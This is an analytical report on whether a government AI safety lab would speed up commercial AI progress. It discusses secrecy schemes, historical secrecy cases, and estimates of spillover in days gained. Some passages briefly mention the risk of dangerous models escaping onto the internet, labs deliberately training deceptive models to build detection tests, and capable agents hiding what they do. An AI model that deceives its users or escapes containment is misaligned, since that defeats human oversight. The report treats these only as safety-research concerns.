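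Hammond would reserve only some of his data centres for the most dangerous work. The others would mostly serve researchers who study how models work internally. He wanted the air gap to keep dangerous models from escaping onto the internet. It would not keep knowledge inside the project, because engineers from the participating companies would still learn from its training runs. Companies outside the project would learn very little, so the plan would protect the leading companies' advantage while letting them all learn the same things.

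Ho and colleagues suggest silos mainly to protect the developers that lend the lab their models. These would also help limit spillover between companies, because a visitor from one developer couldn't access work on a rival's model. They also want an internal review that limits leaks while still exposing results to scientific criticism. Their licensing plan, however, would spread the lab's knowledge, because it offers countries cheap access to commercially useful inventions to persuade them to join. A lab that needed to attract members would be under pressure to produce inventions worth licensing.

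The Centre for Future Generations proposes the most detailed scheme. A new programme would spend three months refining its plan, and the leadership would then place it in the upper or lower security tier. Upper-tier work would nearly always happen in-house, with very little outside collaboration. Partial members would pay less and see only lower-tier work. Companies could help fund a programme and supply staff or data in exchange for part of the intellectual property. Teams would share information by default, and one that hid it without a clear security reason could lose its programme.

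This scheme has two weaknesses as a defence against spillover. The leadership would choose a programme's tier before anyone knew what the research would produce, so it would need a quick way to move a programme to a higher tier partway through. The rules for releasing models also depend on how dangerous the finished model is, but a safe model can still come from a training recipe that would save a leading company months of work. The lab would need to decide separately whether to release the recipe.

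### Wartime patents under secrecy orders

Good evidence of how secrecy affects innovation is rare because secret inventions are usually missing from the data. Daniel Gross, who also co-wrote the study of wartime research contracts, found a case where they later appeared in the data. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from telling anyone about the invention or applying for a patent abroad. Most of the orders covered war technologies such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

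Gross compared the technologies in which a company had received secrecy orders with the company's other technologies. Companies shifted their patenting away from the affected technologies, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after most of the orders had ended. The orders also made it harder to sell products based on the secret inventions and held back later inventions that would have built on them. But they do seem to have achieved their purpose of keeping the technology out of public view.

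The result is less certain because the officials didn't choose inventions at random. They picked the technologies the military wanted most, and demand for those would have changed after 1945 anyway. A company that filed fewer patents may also have continued its research without disclosing it. Still, the long duration of the effect suggests that people move away from subjects in which they can't publish or profit.

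Secrecy orders would do little in AI, because they apply only to patent applications. Their effect on researchers is more relevant. Academics build careers on publications, so if a lab classified its work on deceptive models, fewer university scientists might be studying the subject after a few years. If the lab classified only its training methods, a similar loss of interest in those methods might be welcome.

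### Public-key cryptography

The best-known case of rediscovery comes from Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this wasn't strictly necessary, but he couldn't find a practical alternative. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use that number to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it, and nobody has found a fast way to work them out from their product on an ordinary computer. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while others listened.

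GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997. By then outsiders had long since found the same things.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In the open | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 |
| Encryption with a product of two primes | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 |

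The secret lasted 27 years but delayed the rest of the world by at most six. Few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. Thousands of engineers now work on training large models, and the leading companies are ahead of any public lab, so keeping an ordinary training method secret might delay others by only a few months.

But GCHQ's discoveries needed little more than pencil and paper, while some of a safety lab's findings would depend on a training run that no company had yet attempted. Others couldn't rediscover those findings until they could afford a similar run, so the lab could keep results from its largest models secret the longest.

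The case also shows the harm in keeping a protective discovery secret. Public-key cryptography now secures online payments and most web traffic. GCHQ made little use of it at the time, and American researchers got the patents and started the company that sold it. If a safety lab found an equally good way to protect AI systems and kept it secret, companies would go on releasing unprotected systems until someone else found the method.

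### Releasing safety findings without the training methods

A lab that kept all its research to itself would lose much of its purpose, because its safety methods have to reach the companies that build powerful models. It could still warn its government that a certain kind of model was dangerous, which is a large part of what Hammond wanted. It could do much more if the US government put all development of human-level AI into a single project, the situation Hastings-Woodhouse analyses. The safety researchers and the people building the models would then work for the same organisation, so the methods could stay inside it. Most of the other plans leave private companies in business, so the safety findings have to leave the lab to reach them.

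Tests for dangerous behaviour are the easiest findings to release. A lab might train a model to deceive its users, learn which questions expose the deception, and publish all but the most sensitive ones. Companies could then use those questions to test their own models without knowing how the lab trained the deceptive model.

Warnings are nearly as easy to share. The lab could announce that models above a certain size tend to hide their mistakes after a certain kind of reinforcement learning. Companies could check the claim on their own systems, but outside scientists without large models would have to trust the lab. Even a warning would confirm that training at that size works well enough to produce a model worth studying.

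Tools for looking inside models are harder to share safely, because researchers have to say which model they studied and how it is built. But the lab could develop a tool on its best model, demonstrate it publicly on an older open one, and say only that it also works on larger models. Companies would then know the tool was worth trying without learning anything about how the lab's best model was made.

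Methods that change how a model behaves are the main problem, because the method is a training recipe. A company can't adopt a better version of RLHF without knowing what data to collect, how to score answers and how to adjust the weights. The lab could hold back some details, but other groups built on DeepSeek's work within months even though it withheld most of its data and settings. A careful company would also need the withheld details to apply the safety method properly.

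The lab could classify its optimiser, its filters for web text and the record of its failed runs, or simply not publish them. This would do little harm to safety, because companies can usually apply a safety method in post-training without that information. It would slow the spread of the kind of knowledge that the best open projects publish today. Companies would still get any new safety method that also makes models more useful, as RLHF did, because the lab would share it as a safety finding.

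The lab could also apply its safety methods to companies' models itself, so that companies would get safer models without learning the methods. Few companies would agree to this unless the law required it, because they already worry that a safety lab might copy their weights. Those that did agree could work out much of what had changed by comparing the model before and after.

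## How much faster industry might go

A rough calculation can show whether a government safety lab is more likely to speed up the industry by days, months or years. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the results are only illustrative.

### A simple estimate

The estimate needs four numbers:

- s is the lab's research effort as a share of the whole industry's.
- u is the share of the lab's work that reaches companies and is new to them.
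- d is the share of the lab's people and chips that companies would otherwise have used.
- λ (the Greek letter lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 0.5, then 10 per cent more effort makes progress about 5 per cent faster.

The change in the speed of progress is then about

λ × s × (u − d)

If an industry has 10,000 researchers and the lab has 500, s is 5 per cent. If the lab hires 300 of its staff from companies (d = 0.6) and its findings save companies the work of 150 researchers (u = 0.3), companies lose the equivalent of 150 researchers, or 1.5 per cent of their effort. With λ at 0.5, the industry slows by 0.75 per cent, or 2.7 days a year.

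If a lab of 3,000 people (s = 30 per cent) hires only 600 from companies and saves them the work of 1,500 researchers (d = 0.2, u = 0.5), companies have a net gain equivalent to 900 researchers. Progress then speeds up by 4.5 per cent, which puts the industry about 16 days ahead after a year.

The lab speeds up the industry only if u is larger than d. A u of 0.5 is generous. If each of the five claims at the start of this report has a 70 per cent chance of holding, u is about 0.17, and even the larger lab slows the industry by 1.6 days a year.

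### How progress responds to effort

Research usually needs more and more people to keep up the same pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculate that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Doubling the number of researchers in one year may also produce less than twice as many ideas, because some researchers will duplicate each other's work. The 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues says there is no consensus on λ. It mostly uses 1 and tries 3/4 as a check, but also says that λ may be lower over short periods than long ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 in one step of its software calculations and 0.14 in another. The larger lab's 16 days would become 33 with λ at 1, 25 with λ at 3/4, and 5 with λ at 0.14.

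The lead doesn't grow by 16 days every year, because the easiest ideas go first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a standard formula for this:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level the technology has reached, and α is a constant. The last term slows growth as A rises.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take both training efficiency and research effort to have roughly tripled each year. If so, a lasting 1 per cent increase in effort eventually makes training about 1 per cent more efficient than it would otherwise have been. The larger lab gives companies 9 per cent more effort, which would eventually make their training about 9 per cent more efficient. At the normal pace, companies would have made that gain in about 29 days.

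| Years after the larger lab opens | Days ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 23 |
| 5 | 27 |
| Long run | 29 |

If the lab closed, the lead would shrink again. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) finds a lower return, 0.825, for computer chess, where the data are best. That return would reduce the long-run lead to 24 days.

### How fast algorithms improve

All of these figures assume that progress comes only from research, but companies also make progress by buying more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continues whatever the lab does, the lab would speed up only the part of progress that comes from research. The size of that part depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate vary widely.

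Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to the same level. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested old and new methods side by side. Cunningham and colleagues report its results as 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale and got a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold, including post-training, and gives an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

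The table recalculates the larger lab's first 16 days for each estimate, with compute growing fivefold.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Days gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small runs | 1.5× | 3 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, frontier runs | 2.5× | 6 |
| Used by Cunningham and colleagues | 3× | 7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 9 |
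| Epoch AI | 10× | 10 |

The highest estimate in the table is nearly seven times the lowest, but the number of days gained only triples. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute stopped growing, the lab's effect would rise back to the full 16 days.

The estimates disagree partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they use and because tests quickly become too easy. Some methods also assume that every company has equally good algorithms at a given time, which is clearly false. Ho suspects that much of the progress really comes from better training data. If he is right, a lab that released a good data recipe could help companies more than one that released a new model design.

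### How large the lab would be

Few companies publish their research budgets, so this estimate is rough. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs. If xAI used the same share, and training Grok-4 cost the estimated $480 million, xAI would have spent about $4.8 billion on research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, which brings the total to about $7.2 billion. Five companies of that size would spend about $36 billion a year.

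This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since xAI may not resemble OpenAI and companies train several models a year. By this estimate, the €30–35 billion that the Centre for Future Generations proposes over three years would make its lab about a third as large as the industry in 2025, close to the larger lab in the example. If Hammond's "several billion" means $5 billion over three years, it would pay for a lab about 5 per cent as large as the industry.

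Both shares would fall quickly. If companies doubled their research spending every year, the share of the Centre's lab would fall to about 8 per cent after two years and 4 per cent after three. To stay at 30 per cent, its budget would have to double every year too. The European Future AI Initiative has little more than €1 billion, probably spread over about five years, which gives it a share of under 1 per cent. Even if all its work was new to companies and it took nothing from them, it would speed them up by about a day a year.

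### What the lab takes, and gives back

Most of the money goes on chips, so d depends more on chips than on hiring. If manufacturers are selling every chip they can make, almost every chip the lab buys is one a company can't have. If they can expand production to meet the lab's order, the lab takes very few chips from companies. Over a few years, they are more likely to expand, so d may start high and then fall.

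Hammond worried about a different kind of crowding out. He thought his project could displace or duplicate the work of existing alignment organisations, and he wanted them to help set its priorities.

People can also return to companies. If the small lab's 300 company recruits all go back after three years, and the lab replaces them with 300 new graduates who would never have joined an AI company, then companies have their own people back and the lab's findings help them as much as 150 extra researchers would. This speeds up the industry by 2.7 days a year. If those graduates also leave for companies three years later, and the lab trains another 300, companies have the equivalent of 450 extra researchers, which speeds up the industry by about 8 days a year.

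The lab therefore slows the industry at first and speeds it up later, even though its research is no more useful than before. The speed-up is larger if the people who return have become better at their jobs, as the studies of job moves suggest. If the lab keeps replacing leavers with people from companies, it never speeds the industry up.

The example assumes the industry stays at 10,000 people. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), OpenAI's staff has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. If the whole industry grew that fast for three years, it would have more than 120,000 people, and the lab's 300 people would be about 0.25 per cent of the total.

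### One large discovery

A few discoveries account for most of the measured progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older kind of network with the transformer in 2017, and most of the rest to a 2022 finding about how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. The study leaves out data and post-training, and it estimates the effect at full scale from much smaller experiments, so those shares may be too high.

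If there are two discoveries of that size in ten years, a lab that does 5 per cent of the research has about a 5 per cent chance of making one within five years. If its discovery would give companies the method six months earlier than they would otherwise have had it, the expected gain is 5 per cent of six months, or about nine days. A lab that did 30 per cent of the research would have about a 30 per cent chance and an expected gain of 55 days.

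The nine-day gain is an average. The lab would have a one-in-twenty chance of making a discovery of this kind, which would bring the industry forward by six months. Six months may be too long, because several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Adding the nine days to the earlier estimate would also count some research twice, since λ is based on all research, including lucky discoveries.

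The small lab slows the industry in most scenarios but has a small chance of speeding it up a lot. For someone worried mainly about the worst case, whether the lab could keep a large discovery secret matters more than its average effect.

### When AI does the research

AI systems do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that the developers of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier. If AI doubles what each company researcher can do and the government lab has only older models, the lab's share of total effort falls by about half.

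Better models also do better research, which leads to better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for this feedback loop to keep itself going without more people or chips, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8) would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. From a survey of Anthropic's staff, they estimate that the increase has been about 9 per cent, and they think their estimate is probably too high.

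At 9 per cent, each gain in efficiency produces a further gain about 0.6 times as large, which produces another, and so on. The total is about 2.4 times the original gain (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …, calculated with the unrounded ratio). In the long run, the larger lab would then put the industry about 70 days ahead instead of 29. But the extra lead builds up slowly. After three years the industry would be about 34 days ahead, compared with 23 without this feedback.

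The calculation gives no finite lead at 15 per cent, because each gain would then produce another at least as large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he can see data that others can't, but he doesn't give a figure for the size of this feedback. If he is right, the 9 per cent figure may already be out of date.

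A safety lab might also contribute to the loop directly. Several alignment plans depend on AI systems that do safety research, and a lab that learned to train a good automated safety researcher would have learned most of how to train a good automated capabilities researcher. I expect that knowledge would matter more than any optimiser the lab published.

### A faster leader and faster followers

The estimates so far treat the industry as one company, but the lab's work would help weaker companies much more than the leader. Suppose the leading company spends $15 billion a year on research, a trailing company $1 billion, and the lab $12 billion. The leader already knows nearly everything the lab finds, so it gains only 5 per cent of the lab's work, worth $600 million. The trailing company gains 30 per cent, worth $3.6 billion.

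With λ at 0.5, the leader speeds up by 2 per cent, or about a week a year. The trailing company more than doubles its speed (√4.6 ≈ 2.1) until it has caught up with what the lab knows. The second estimate is probably too high, because a small company can't absorb several times as much research as it produces.

AI developers behind the frontier already catch up quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match a level others have already reached fell about sixtyfold a year, or nearly 30 per cent a month. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. At that rate, if the lab's papers let a follower use a training method one month sooner, a $100 million training run would cost about $71 million. Some of the sixtyfold fall probably comes from training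 on stronger models' answers, which followers can do without a lab's help.

The companies just behind the leader have less to gain. In late 2025, the ten best models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* were within about 0.2 points of each other, on a scale where the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year. A lab's findings could therefore help these companies catch up by at most about four months, which is similar to the lag of the best open models.

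### The extra year or two

Amodei wrote in a September 2026 essay that if slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time to work on alignment, the risk would fall greatly. The larger lab's 27-day lead after five years would use up between 4 and 7 per cent of that year or two.

If safety researchers lose 27 days out of a year, the lab has to add roughly 8 per cent to everyone else's safety research to make up for it, or roughly 4 per cent if they lose 27 days out of two years. The Centre's lab, which would devote a large share of its resources to basic research, could probably manage that. If the lab made a large discovery that brought critical capabilities forward by six months, and researchers would otherwise have had a year, it would have to do as much safety research as everyone else combined to make up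 for the lost time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei made a more concrete offer. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. This is close to the 16 days that the larger lab adds in a year, but it probably delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

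Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly small. He optimistically assumes that a runaway process would take six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary and would require an international agreement. If so, neither spillover that sped up the industry by a few weeks nor a lab that added a few per cent to safety research would change the outcome much.

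### What a lab near the frontier learns and leaks

Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to any great extent. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models can teach us a great deal about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. A government lab that trained only small models could study how a network stores facts, but not how a capable agent hides what it is doing.

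Training large models also teaches the lab which methods work best at scale, which is what companies would most like to know. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that some methods help more as training runs get larger. One might halve the compute needed for a small model and cut it a thousandfold for a very large one. Researchers can find this out only by testing the method at many sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured progress to a few methods of this kind. A lab with a frontier-sized cluster would find such methods during its normal safety work, so s and u in the formula rise together as the lab gets closer to the frontier.

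A lab could choose to stay about six months behind the leading companies. Its models would still be capable enough to deceive, and the leaders would already know most of its training methods, so it would mainly help the companies behind them. But it would also find each new danger about six months after the leaders had built models with it. The lab could make up some of that time by borrowing the companies' newest models for tests, as Britain's institute does, and training its own only for experiments that need control over how a model learned. Anthropic has less room to stay behind. Amodei writes that it is easier to pull other companies towards safer practices when ahead of them, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.
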